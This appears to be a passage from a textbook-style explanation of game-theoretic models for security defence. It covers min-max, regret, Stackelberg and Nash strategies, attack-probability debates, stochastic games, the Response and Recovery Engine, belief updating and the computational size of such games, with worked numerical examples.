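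The usual response is to assume that the attacker has ample resources. Brown and colleagues suggest assuming ten simultaneous strikes on substations in one region, because more would be hard to believe. Occasionally a defender can guarantee a result without estimating the attacker's resources at all. In the Petroleum Reserve model, security zones with a ten-mile radius around the two storage sites preserve three-quarters of the system's capacity, however many attacks there are elsewhere.

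A model described as "minimax" may not use the maximum damage as its criterion. Musman and Turner's software works out the paths an attacker could take through a network and estimates the chance of success and the resulting harm for each one. Its risk score sums the expected harm over all the paths, so it can exceed the harm any single attack would cause. For risk-averse organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, Musman and Turner suggest using the largest expected harm from any single path instead. This is closer to the min-max damage, but it is still an average over whether the attack succeeds or fails.

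The bound can be loose or imperfect and still help to allocate money. In an example with 55,296 possible combinations of defences, buying every defence costs $250,000. Musman and Turner find that a well-chosen set costing about $39,000 achieves 89% of the risk reduction from buying them all.

### Using what is known about the attacker's aims

A defender who ignores the attacker's aims may miss a chance to exploit them. Suppose the intruder in the file-server game only wants money. Encryption earns him a ransom worth 60 unless the administrator isolates the server. The customer records earn him 30 unless the administrator resets the credentials. Defacing the website earns nothing.

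In the Stackelberg version, if the administrator isolates with probability 0.66 and resets otherwise, the intruder earns an average of 60 × 0.34 = 20.4 from encrypting the records and 30 × 0.66 = 19.8 from copying them. He therefore encrypts, and the expected damage is 43.8, about 11 less than the 55 that the min-max mixture guarantees. But if the administrator has misjudged him and he prefers to copy, the expected damage is 63, which is 8 more than the guaranteed level.

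Now suppose that the administrator and the intruder move simultaneously. In the Nash equilibrium, the administrator isolates with probability 2/3, which makes encryption and copying equally profitable for the intruder. The intruder encrypts with probability 5/12, which makes isolating and resetting lead to the same expected damage. That damage is 55, the same as the value of the zero-sum game, but the administrator's equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that it will be no higher. If the intruder copies every time, the expected damage rises to about 63.

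So the best Stackelberg commitment is almost exactly the Nash strategy (it would be 2/3 if the intruder always broke ties in the administrator's favour), while the min-max strategy is 1/2. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* explains why. In a zero-sum game with finitely many options, the minimax, Nash and Stackelberg strategies are all the same. The deployed guard-scheduling games aren't zero-sum, but their simplified payoffs depend only on which target is hit and whether it is guarded, and covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The file-server game has this structure without watching and defacing, since isolating covers the files and resetting covers the records.

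In any such game, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the *attacker's* best payoff. The proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. In the example, this changes the attacker's equilibrium probability of encrypting from 5/12 to 1/3, but the defender's probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3. It follows that the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that the two sides can play their parts of different equilibria and the result is still an equilibrium.

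The paper also uses "minimax" for strategies that minimise the attacker's best payoff, which can be confusing because they don't necessarily minimise the defender's worst damage. In one of its examples, the defender has one guard for three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker. Catching the attacker is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the defender at the first, second and third target respectively, and failing to catch him is worth 0. To minimise the attacker's best payoff, the defender should cover each target with probability 1/3. To maximise his own guaranteed payoff, he should cover them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. This guarantees him an expected payoff of 6/11, whereas equal coverage guarantees only 1/3.

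Stackelberg strategies are also Nash strategies if any part of a permitted patrol is itself permitted. This condition holds for the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, because each one covers a single target, but not for the air marshals, who have to fly complete tours.

Another example in the paper shows what can then go wrong. One guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants to hit 3 or 4. Target 1 gives him 5 uncovered and 2 covered, while target 2 gives him 4 uncovered and 3 covered. The defender would much rather have him attack target 1. If the attacker is watching, the defender should cover the first pair only half the time, because covering it more often would make him switch to target 2. If he isn't watching, the defender should always cover the first pair, because covering targets 3 and 4 is wasted time.

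In experiments on games that break the condition, such conflicts were very rare. They were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

The rules also differ in what the players must know. The defender must know the attacker's payoffs to find a Stackelberg strategy, while the attacker needs to see only the defender's probabilities. A Nash equilibrium generally requires each side to know the other's payoffs, an assumption that is harder to justify between enemies. The defender needs only his own damage table to find a min-max strategy.

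### How one attack can dictate the answer

Min-max damage has a weakness even when the table is accurate. Suppose the modeller adds a fourth attack, wiping the company's backups, which causes damage of 200 if the administrator isolates the server or keeps watching, and 199 if he resets the credentials.

The worst cases are now 200, 199 and 200, so the min-max response changes from isolating to resetting. This reduces the damage by 1 if the intruder wipes the backups, but raises it from 20 to 90 if the intruder encrypts the server. Mixing responses doesn't help, because any chance of isolating raises the expected damage from the new attack above 199. If that attack caused damage of 200 in every row, all three responses would tie, even though watching is worse than isolating in every other column.

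*Minimax regret* avoids this. The regret for response r and attack a is the damage minus the smallest damage that any response could have achieved against that attack:

regret(r, a) = D(r, a) − min over r′ of D(r′, a).

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolate the server** | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| **Reset all credentials** | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| **Keep watching** | 80 | 70 | 10 | 1 | 80 |

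The defender chooses the response with the smallest maximum regret, which is isolating whether or not the fourth attack is included. Regret excludes damage that no response could prevent.

However, regret also has a flaw, because adding a response that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. If the administrator facing the original three attacks could also shut down the customer database, the damages would be 105, 5 and 65. This response has a maximum regret of 85, so he won't choose it. But it reduces the smallest damage that copying can do to 5, which raises the maximum regret of isolating from 50 to 75. The maximum regret of resetting is still 70, so he should now reset. Under min-max damage, he would isolate with or without the new response, since its worst case is 105.

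Minimising regret also does not cap the damage, because a defender can have small regrets and still suffer a ruinous loss if the alternatives would have been nearly as bad. The min-max figure is more useful for a company that could go bankrupt. When an attack does almost the same damage in every row, a simple remedy is to solve the table again without it. If the answer changes, the modeller should check whether the small differences in that attack's column are real. A difference of 1 in 200 is almost certainly smaller than the error in the estimate.

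### The dispute over attack probabilities

If the administrator can put probabilities on the attacks, he can choose the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose he thinks the intruder will encrypt with probability 0.1, copy with 0.8 and deface with 0.1. The expected loss is then 71 for isolating, 38 for resetting and 96 for watching, so he should reset.

The administrator doesn't need exact probabilities, only to know whether copying is less than 1.4 times as likely as encryption. If it is, isolating is better, and otherwise resetting is at least as good. The intruder's optimal mix of 7/12 copying and 5/12 encryption has exactly this ratio, so isolating and resetting lead to the same expected damage. But an intruder who realises that the administrator will reset can encrypt the server and cause damage of 90.

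Risk analysts have argued about whether estimates like these make sense for intelligent adversaries. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for accidents in nuclear reactors. For each target, analysts multiply the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the consequences if it does.

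Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that every probability, whether of an attack or a natural disaster, depends on what the analyst currently knows. The department has a good practical reason to want attack probabilities, because it has to divide limited money among many possible projects. Any division favours some targets over others, even if nobody writes down a probability.

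Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can react to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. He would then pick the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might pick whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right only because he followed it, and a random ranking would have been right for the same reason.

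A defender could keep the estimates secret, so Brown and Cox's main example doesn't rely on a leak. An attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of succeeding, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a conventional analysis puts the whole defence against plan B.

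Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B will work. He uses it if it will, which has probability 0.6, and otherwise tries plan A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only against B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender's probabilities for the two plans were correct, but the attacker acted on information that the defender didn't have.

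Data on past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In another of their invented examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, yet B is the bigger weakness against both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. A has the higher overall rate because elite attackers made most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers made most of the B attacks. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, but pushing attackers from A to B would raise their success rate.

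These examples show that it is dangerous to treat attack probabilities as fixed inputs, but not that attack probabilities are useless. Brown and Cox say that the conventional answer to their main example is right if the attacker can't learn much before he acts. They also accept that a defender can use decision trees or game trees to model what the attacker might find out.

*Adversarial risk analysis* is an attempt to do this systematically. Rios and Rios Insua introduced it with David Banks in 2009, mainly for auctions, and later applied it to terrorist attacks in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The defender minimises expected loss, but derives the attack probabilities from a model of the attacker's decision. She writes down probability distributions for what the attacker values and how likely he thinks each attack is to succeed, and works out his best attack for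 each draw from these distributions. The probability of an attack is the share of draws in which it is best.

The attacker's best choice also depends on what he expects the defender to do. To model that, the defender has to consider how he sees her decision, which depends on how he thinks she sees his, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua continue for as many levels as the defender has information about, then use a distribution that reflects ignorance and check whether the answer is sensitive to it.

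In the file-server game, the administrator's best choice can be very sensitive to what the intruder expects. Suppose a ransom is worth 60 to the intruder, and the records are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to him. If he expects the administrator to isolate or reset with equal probability, he encrypts whenever the records are worth less than 60, so encryption has probability 0.6 and copying 0.4. The expected damage is then 44 for isolating and 66 for resetting, so the administrator should isolate. But if the intruder expects him to isolate with probability 0.8, the expected gain from encryption is 60 × 0.2 = 12, and the intruder prefers to copy the records if they are worth more than 15. Copying now has probability 0.85. The expected damage is 71 for isolating and 39 for resetting, so the administrator should reset.

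Rios and Rios Insua object that game theory usually assumes each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, which is unrealistic in counterterrorism. This is a strong objection to Nash equilibrium, but it has little force against min-max damage, which uses no information about the attacker's payoffs.

The stronger objection to min-max damage is that it ignores information the defender has. In one of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on every flight. With marshals, the government's expected utility is 72 if terrorists attempt a hijacking and 80 if they don't. Without marshals, the corresponding figures are 28 and 100, so the marshals are worthwhile only if the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. A worst-case planner would deploy them even if he thought an attempt was extremely unlikely.

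### Between the average and the worst case

As a compromise, Brown and Cox recommend minimising the largest expected loss over a set of plausible probability distributions over attacks. This is the same as minimising expected loss if the set contains only one distribution, and the same as minimising the maximum damage if it contains every distribution.

For example, suppose the administrator puts the probability of defacing at 0.1 and the probability of copying between 0.5 and 0.9, with encryption making up the rest. The largest expected loss is then 77 if he isolates, when copying has probability 0.9, and 56 if he resets, when copying has probability 0.5, so he should reset. This uses what he knows about the intruder without requiring exact probabilities, but the expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 56 only if the true probabilities are within his range.

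Chance can also affect the damage after both sides have chosen. Suppose there is a 10% risk that a credential reset comes too late to stop the copying. The damage is 30 if the reset is in time and 125 if it isn't, which averages 39.5. The administrator could enter either 39.5 or 125 in the table. Entering 125 would raise the worst case for resetting from 90 to 125.

Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies games in which each player can judge such risks by something between the average and the worst case. His main example is the *entropic* measure, which for damages dₖ with probabilities pₖ is

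(1/θ) · log of the sum over k of pₖ exp(θdₖ).

A higher θ means more caution. For the late reset, the measure is about 45 at θ = 0.01, 80 at θ = 0.05 and 113 at θ = 0.2. It approaches the average of 39.5 as θ falls to zero, and 125 as θ grows.

One can read the formula as a game against an opponent who chooses the probabilities to maximise the expected damage minus a penalty, which grows as the probabilities move away from the originals. When θ is small, the penalty is so heavy that the probabilities hardly change, but as θ grows the penalty weakens, until the opponent can put nearly all the weight on the worst outcome.

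Sinha applies entropic measures only to chance events outside the players' control, so the attacker still picks his best attack and the defender still has to know the attacker's payoffs. In a test based on 1,592 recorded elephant locations in Lobéké National Park, more cautious poachers spread their attacks over more areas, and the defender concentrated patrols where elephants were most common. Allowing for attitudes to risk helped most when the poachers were very cautious and each patrol could visit only one area. The gain was close to zero when patrols could visit several areas.

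On the original file-server table, the various rules give different answers, and they require different information.

| Rule | Information needed besides the damage table | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max damage, pure | none | isolate (damage at most 80) |
| Min-max damage, mixed | none, but the draw must stay secret | isolate or reset with equal probability (expected damage at most 55) |
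| Minimax regret | none | isolate (regret at most 50) |
| Expected loss | attack probabilities, here 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 | reset (expected damage 38) |
| Stackelberg commitment | the intruder's payoffs | isolate with probability 0.66 (expected damage 43.8) |
| Adversarial risk analysis | distributions for the intruder's payoffs and beliefs | isolate or reset, depending on what he expects |
| Largest expected loss over a set | a range for the attack probabilities | reset (expected damage at most 56) |

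A defender with a small table can try several of these rules in a few minutes. In the file-server game, the administrator's choice depends mainly on whether copying is more than 1.4 times as likely as encryption. If he has good evidence that it is, and no reason to think the intruder is anticipating his response, he should reset. Otherwise he should isolate, or toss a coin if the intruder can't see the result and the company could survive a loss of 90.

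## Modelling attacks that unfold over several steps

In the file-server table, the incident ends once each side has moved. An administrator who can't randomise should then isolate the server, because the worst-case damage is 80, compared with 90 for resetting the credentials. But isolating the server leaves the stolen password valid. Suppose that each time the administrator reconnects the server, the intruder has a 50% chance of returning and starting the same game again, whereas a reset shuts him out for good. Isolating every time then leads to expected damage of up to 80 + 40 + 20 + … = 160. Isolating once and resetting if he returns leads to at most 80 + 0.5 × 90 = 125. Resetting straight away leads to at most 90, so it is now the better response.

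A single table could represent this if its rows were complete plans, but it would be very large and would not show that the second visit poses the same problem as the first. A *stochastic game* keeps the small tables instead. In Raghavan's description, the next table depends on the current one and on the entry the players have just selected.

Real intrusions often unfold over several steps. *Game Theory with Learning for Cyber Security Monitoring* (Chung, 2015) describes an incident at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The intruder logged in from a known machine at 09:52, changed the file of authorised keys at 09:59, downloaded malware at 11:19 and tried to take full control of the machine a minute later. The early steps did little harm by themselves. *Game-Theoretic Intrusion Response and Recovery* (Zonouz, 2011) criticises an earlier response system for using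 a single-step game, which an attacker can defeat with a sequence of actions that are each negligible.

### One more move for the attacker

Suppose a system has two components, A and B, and B is the backup for A. The *state* records which of them the attacker controls. There are four states in the *state space*, with these invented damage figures:

| State | Neither compromised | Only A | Only B | Both |
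|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Damage** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 20 |

The attacker controls A, and the defender can remove him by restarting A at a cost of 3. If the defender ignores what the attacker might do next, waiting costs 4, so restarting is barely worthwhile.

Now the attacker can make one move after the response. If the defender has restarted A, the attacker's best move is to take B, which causes damage of 6, because retaking A causes only 4. The total is 3 + 6 = 9. If the defender has waited, the attacker takes B as well and the damage is 20.

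The difference between the two responses has grown from 1 to 11, because leaving A under the attacker's control puts him one step from the high-cost state. If a restart cost 5 instead of 3, a defender who ignored the next move would wait, although counting that move gives a total cost of 11 for restarting and 20 for waiting. Waiting becomes the better response only if a restart costs more than 14.

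A change from one state to another is called a *transition*. The example assumes that every attack works, but a stochastic game can give each transition a probability. If attacks succeed half the time, restarting gives an expected total of 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, and waiting gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12.

The state has to include whatever affects the next move, which may be more than a list of compromised machines. Chung's states represent how far the intrusion has gone, from no malicious action to a login, a download and finally running malware. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), the state lists the security controls the attacker can try next and how often he has failed at each one. This lets him give up on a control after repeated failures and try another.

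### Working backwards

For a longer game, call one response followed by one attack a round, and count the damage in the table at the end of every round. Let V(s) be the smallest worst-case total that the defender can guarantee from state s onwards. If the attacker sees each response before he moves, then

V(s) = min over r of { c(r) + max over a of [ d(s″) + γV(s″) ] }.

Here c(r) is the cost of response r, s″ is the state after response r and attack a, and d(s″) is the damage in that state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rounds. If an attack can fail, the expression in square brackets becomes an average over the possible next states. If a response can fail, the defender also averages over the states that might result from it, and the attacker chooses his best attack in each.

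The defender solves the recursion backwards, starting from the last round. No rounds follow it, so V(s″) is zero and the formula gives the totals of 9 and 20 from above. The defender then substitutes those results into the right-hand side to solve the round before.

To see what the extra rounds add, suppose restarting B also costs 3, the defender can restart only one component per round, and a full shutdown clears both at a cost of 16. If γ = 0.9 and attacks always succeed, the values are as follows.

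| Rounds left | Neither compromised | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| **2** | 14.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 30.1 |
| **Unlimited** | 87 | 90 | 90 | 103 |

The last column shows why the number of rounds matters. When the attacker holds both components, restarting one is pointless because he retakes it at once. With one round left, a shutdown costs 16 and he then takes B, which brings the total to 22, so the defender should accept the damage of 20. With two rounds left, waiting costs 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 and a shutdown costs 16 + 14.1 = 30.1, so the defender should choose the shutdown.

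Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, proves that with a fixed number of rounds, the players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and the round. With discounting and no fixed end, they have optimal strategies that depend only on the state, which are Shapley's stationary strategies. The second result is convenient for modelling attacks because nobody knows how many moves an intruder has left.

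### What the discount factor means

Without discounting, any damage that recurs forever adds up to infinity, so the defender can't compare two strategies that both allow it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, damage of 20 in every round adds up to 200.

Shapley's original game has a positive probability of stopping after every move instead of a discount factor. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) shows that this has the same effect: if the damage in a round is at most M and the probability of stopping is always at least s, the expected total is at most M/s. A discount factor of 0.9 is therefore equivalent to a 10% chance after each round that the incident ends, perhaps because the intruder gives up or the police arrest him. The modeller can thus choose γ from data on how long incidents last.

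The choice can change the defender's response. In the two-component example with unlimited rounds, a full shutdown is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.15, so a defender who expects the attacker to leave almost immediately should not choose one.

Discounting can also describe the attacker's impatience. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, reaching the target at time T is worth e^(−λT) to the attacker, so delay alone reduces his gain. The defender moves only once, dividing a fixed amount of protection among the controls before the attack begins.

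For a system that faces attacks for years, the modeller may prefer to minimise the long-run average damage per round. According to the article *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that such games also have a value. Their proof came almost three decades after Shapley's.

### When both sides move at once

The recursion above is for a *turn-based* game, in which only one player chooses at a time. Shapley's players choose simultaneously, which *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* calls a *concurrent* game. The minimum followed by a maximum is then the wrong calculation, because the attacker can't see the response. Shapley replaces it with the value of a small zero-sum table in each state:

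V(s) = value of the table with entries D(s, r, a) + γ · sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, r, a) V(s′).

D(s, r, a) is the damage in the current round, and P(s′ | s, r, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. Each entry is the immediate damage plus the discounted expected damage from later rounds.

The file-server game with a returning intruder is a stochastic game with one state. The 50% chance of his return takes the place of the discount factor, and the table contains its own value:

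| | a1: encrypt the file server | a2: copy customer records | a3: deface the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolate the server** | 20 + 0.5V | 80 + 0.5V | 50 + 0.5V |
| **Reset all credentials** | 90 | 30 | 50 |

Watching also leaves the password valid, so isolating still dominates watching. If the administrator isolates with probability 1/2, encryption and copying each cause expected damage of 55 + 0.25V, and defacing causes 5 less. So V = 55 + 0.25V, which gives V ≈ 73.3.

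One can find the same number by guessing V = 0, solving the table, putting the result back into the entries and repeating. This gives 55, then 68.75, 72.2 and 73.0. Kalogiannis, following Shapley, proves that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − s, where s is again the smallest probability of stopping. The process therefore converges to the same answer from any starting guess.

The administrator's probabilities are the same as in the single-move game, but the intruder now encrypts with probability 0.72 rather than 5/12. This is because a reset ends the incident, which makes it more attractive to the administrator, and encryption is the most damaging attack against a reset. If the intruder could see each response before acting, the administrator would reset every time and the worst case would be 90, so keeping the random draw secret lowers the worst case by almost 17.

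### The Response and Recovery Engine

Zonouz's Response and Recovery Engine models attack and response on a computer network as a turn-based stochastic game. It receives alerts from intrusion detection software, works out what the attacker may have achieved, and sends commands to agents that carry out the chosen response. Local engines protect individual machines, and a global engine on a separate server handles responses that affect the whole network.

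An administrator would struggle to list every state and transition by hand, as Lye and Wing did for their 18 states. The engine generates them from an *attack-response tree*, which experts draw in advance. The root of the tree is the event the defender wants to avoid, such as the loss of a database's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The events that could cause it are below it, joined by gates. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. For example, a web service becomes unavailable if the web server is compromised *or* the domain name server is corrupted.

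The tree's leaves are concrete consequences that alerts can report, such as a database crash, so the expert doesn't have to think of every method an attacker might use to cause them. However, the attacker in the model can do only what the leaves describe, so a missing leaf has the same effect as a missing column in a table.

Some events in the tree also have a response attached. In the web example, the defender can switch to a second web server if the first is compromised. A successful response clears all the leaves beneath the event it is attached to.

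The engine turns the tree into a game in three steps:

1. It gives each leaf one binary digit, which is 1 if the consequence has occurred and 0 if it hasn't. A tree with n leaves therefore has 2ⁿ states.
2. For each available response, it adds a transition that sets the digits of the leaves beneath that response to 0. Doing nothing is always one of the options.
3. For each digit that is still 0, it adds an attack that sets the digit to 1.

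The probability of each transition comes from the agents' records of how often an action has succeeded. This is better than setting the probabilities by intuition, though records of past responses contain little information about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### Leader, follower and the unknown reward

The engine is the leader in a Stackelberg game. It chooses a response, the attacker observes it and chooses an attack, and the engine moves again. Zonouz objects to the simultaneous moves in Lye and Wing's model because the administrator can learn from alerts, at least roughly, what the attacker has done before having to respond. This objection is reasonable when alerts arrive quickly. If the attacker can make several moves before an alert appears, strict alternation gives the defender more chances to respond than the defender would really have.

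Zonouz calls the game non-zero-sum, since the attacker has a reward of his own. But that reward depends on the attacker's final goal, which the engine usually doesn't know. The engine therefore assumes that he will take the action that is worst for the defender, and chooses the response that maximises the smallest total reward it can be sure of. This is the *maximin* rule. Replacing each reward with a damage figure of the opposite sign turns it into the min-max rule, because

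max over r of min over a of −D(r, a) = −(min over r of max over a of D(r, a)).

The engine does not use the attacker's own reward, so it solves the game as if it were zero-sum. Its recursion has the same structure as the recursion for the two components, except that it discounts by √γ after each player's move, for a total discount of γ per full round.

The engine's reward does differ from the earlier damage figures in how it treats costs. For a response a that moves the system from state s to state s′, it is

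r(s, a, s′) = (δ(s) − δ(s′))^τ₁ · C(a)^τ₂.

δ(s) is the probability that the root event has occurred, C(a) is the cost of the response, τ₁ is between 0 and 1, and τ₂ is zero or negative. With τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = −1, the reward is the fall in probability divided by the cost.

Dividing by the cost can favour cheap responses that achieve little. Suppose the root event is certain to have occurred and would cause damage of 100. A response that lowers its probability by 0.1 at a cost of 1 earns a reward of 0.1, while one that lowers it by 0.9 at a cost of 10 earns only 0.09. Yet the expected damage plus the cost of the response is 91 for the cheap response and only 20 for the expensive one. The recursion may correct some of this by looking further ahead.

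### A power-grid control network

Zonouz illustrates the engine with the computers that monitor and control a small power grid. The grid has three generators, any one of which can supply all the customers. The tree for the whole network has 12 leaves:

- three sensors and three generator controllers
- the server that estimates the condition of the grid from the sensors' noisy readings
- the local network, the database and the web server
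- the operator interface
- the server that calculates how much power each generator should produce.

Each leaf shows whether that part is compromised, based on information from the local engines. The root event is the compromise of the control network, through either failure to supply power or sending incorrect reports.

Suppose one generator controller and the operator interface are compromised. The state is 000100000010, with a 1 for each compromised part. The engine has three possible responses: restart the generator controller, switch to a spare operator interface that is already running, or do nothing. It can't do both repairs at once because each needs an operator's help and there are too few operators. The attacker can compromise any of the ten remaining parts, so the engine evaluates 13 transitions from this state.

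The engine switches the interface. If it did anything else, the attacker could compromise the server that calculates the generators' output, which would complete the failure of the control system and cut off the power.

| Response | Attack on the calculating server | Generators still under sound control |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch the interface** | the spare interface still works | two |
| **Restart the generator controller** | control fails | three |
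| **Do nothing** | control fails | two |

The engine can deal with the generator controller later because two generators remain and one is enough. The attacker needs two more moves to cut off the power by that route, and the engine gets a turn in between. With the interface compromised, he needs only one more move.

A fixed rule that repaired the part most valuable in itself might restart the generator. The engine instead compares how close each repair would leave the attacker to the root event, as in the two-component example, where B was dangerous mainly because the attacker already had A.

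Zonouz leaves the costs and probabilities out of the diagram, so the example illustrates the reasoning but doesn't test it. The result also depends on the gates. If compromising the local network were enough to cut off the power, the attacker could do that after any of the three responses, and the worst case after his next move would be the same for all of them. A single severe attack can make every row of a table look equally bad in the same way.

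### When the defender isn't sure of the state

So far the defender has known which components are compromised. In practice he has alerts, some of them false, and some intrusions produce no alert. In Chung's model, an attacker who downloads rare or new malware looks like an ordinary user fetching a file, so the defender can distinguish fewer states than the attacker can.

The engine handles this by giving each leaf a probability instead of a definite 0 or 1. Suppose component A is compromised with probability 0.1 before any alert arrives. A certain alert appears with probability 0.8 if A is compromised and 0.05 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the alert is

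(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

This is enough to change the response. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker is in the network and about to move, and that B is clean, but doesn't know whether A is compromised. Restarting A leads to a total of 9 either way. Waiting leads to 20 if A is compromised and 6 if it isn't, so the expected total is 6 + 14q, where q is the probability that A is compromised. Restarting is better if q is above 3/14, or about 21%, so the defender should wait before the alert and restart A after it.

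When there are several alerts, the engine multiplies their probabilities. A second alert with the same error rates would raise the estimate from 0.64 to 0.97. This is correct only if the alerts are independent given whether A is compromised. If the same harmless packet tends to trigger both, the second alert adds no information and the estimate should stay at 0.64. The formula also includes only the alerts that have arrived, so the absence of an expected alert doesn't lower the estimate.

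A *belief state* is a list of probabilities, one for each state the system may be in. The engine calculates it from the leaves:

b(s) = product over all leaves l of δ(l) if l is 1 in state s, or 1 − δ(l) if l is 0.

δ(l) is the probability that consequence l has occurred. If it is 0.64 for A and 0.1 for B, the belief state is as follows.

| | Neither compromised | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
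| **If A and B are independent** | 0.324 | 0.576 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| **If the attacker can reach B only through A** | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the leaves are independent, as in the first row. Attacks that unfold over several steps tend to break this assumption, because intruders use one machine to reach the next. In the second row, A and B have the same individual probabilities as in the first, but the most expensive state is over 50% more likely.

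The same problem affects the gates. The engine multiplies the probabilities of an AND gate's inputs, and for an OR gate it subtracts from 1 the probability that none of the inputs has occurred. Zonouz notes that dependent inputs require joint probabilities instead, and there are many more of these to estimate.

### Updating the belief

After each move, the defender updates the belief state. He first works out how the response and any attack may have changed the state, then applies Bayes' rule to the new alerts. For example, if a restart of A works 90% of the time, the probability that A is compromised falls from 0.64 to 0.064 after a restart. Another alert of the same type then raises that probability to 0.52.

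This calculation assumes that the attacker did nothing after the restart. If the defender expects him to attack A again at once and to succeed half the time, the probability before the alert is 0.064 + 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.53, and the alert raises it to 0.95. The same alert can therefore lead to different beliefs, depending on what the defender thinks the attacker is doing.

In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) makes the attacker's strategy an explicit input to the defender's belief. In an equilibrium, the defender computes this belief using the attacker's equilibrium strategy, so the probabilities are correct only if the attacker follows that strategy.

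*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) includes a simple game with three states: no intrusion, an intrusion in progress, and the end of the game. The defender sees only alerts, so while the game lasts his belief is a single number, the probability that an intrusion is in progress. For a related problem in which the attacker's behaviour is fixed, Hammar proves that the best strategy has a threshold structure, like the 21% rule for restarting A.

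### What the attacker knows

Hammar assumes that the attacker knows the true state and sees everything the defender sees, because some attackers are insiders and because a defender who doesn't know how much the attacker has learned should prepare for the worst. The defender's guarantee then also covers less informed attackers, as in Brown and colleagues' models of physical attacks. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) makes the same point for network defence.

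Zonouz's recursion for belief states is less cautious. In it, the attacker chooses the action that is worst on average over the defender's belief, as though he were as unsure as the defender about which machines he controlled. Suppose exactly one of A and B is compromised, each with probability 1/2, and the defender waits. If the attacker knows which machine he controls, he takes the other, and the damage is 20. If he doesn't know, his best choice is to attack B, and the expected damage is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 6 = 13.

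Zonouz writes that the attacker can't cause more damage than the engine predicts. For a known state, this holds on average if the tree and the probabilities are right and the players alternate. When the state is uncertain, an attacker who knows what he has compromised can exceed the prediction. To restore the guarantee, the model has to let him choose separately in each state, as Hammar's does. The engine's usual shortcut of acting on the single most likely state doesn't restore it, because it ignores the less likely states.

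A model that assumes a fully informed attacker can make the defender too pessimistic, because a real intruder often has to explore the network and may not know whether anyone has noticed him. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) therefore gives both sides only partial observations. Its states include each device's configuration, vulnerabilities and defences, and whether the attacker has compromised it. Partial observation is more realistic, but the defender then has to estimate what the attacker can see. If he underestimates it, the damage can again be higher than predicted.

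## Estimating the size of the game and the cost of solving it

The recursion for a game over states fits on one line, but solving it means working through every state. Counting the states and options before building the model takes a few minutes and often shows that no computer could solve it as planned.

### Counting options

If a response places k teams on n sites, with at most one team per site, there are n! / (k!(n − k)!) possible responses. Five teams on 20 sites give 15,504. If the attacker picks one site, the table has 15,504 × 20 = 310,080 entries, which a laptop can handle. Ten teams on 100 sites give about 1.7 × 10^13 responses. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each response, and storing these at eight bytes each would take about 138 terabytes.

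The attack set grows in the same way when the attacker can hit several targets at once. Shakarian, Lei and Lindelauf (2014), in *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure*, study a game in which the attacker destroys a limited number of nodes in a power grid and the defender hardens a limited number beforehand. With 100 nodes and a limit of three on each side, each player has 166,751 options, including doing nothing, so the table has about 28 billion entries.

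Such a table would fit on a disk, but each entry in this game requires a simulation. When a node fails, power takes other routes, some lines overload and fail, and the power moves again until no more lines fail. If each simulation takes a millisecond, filling in the table takes almost eleven months.

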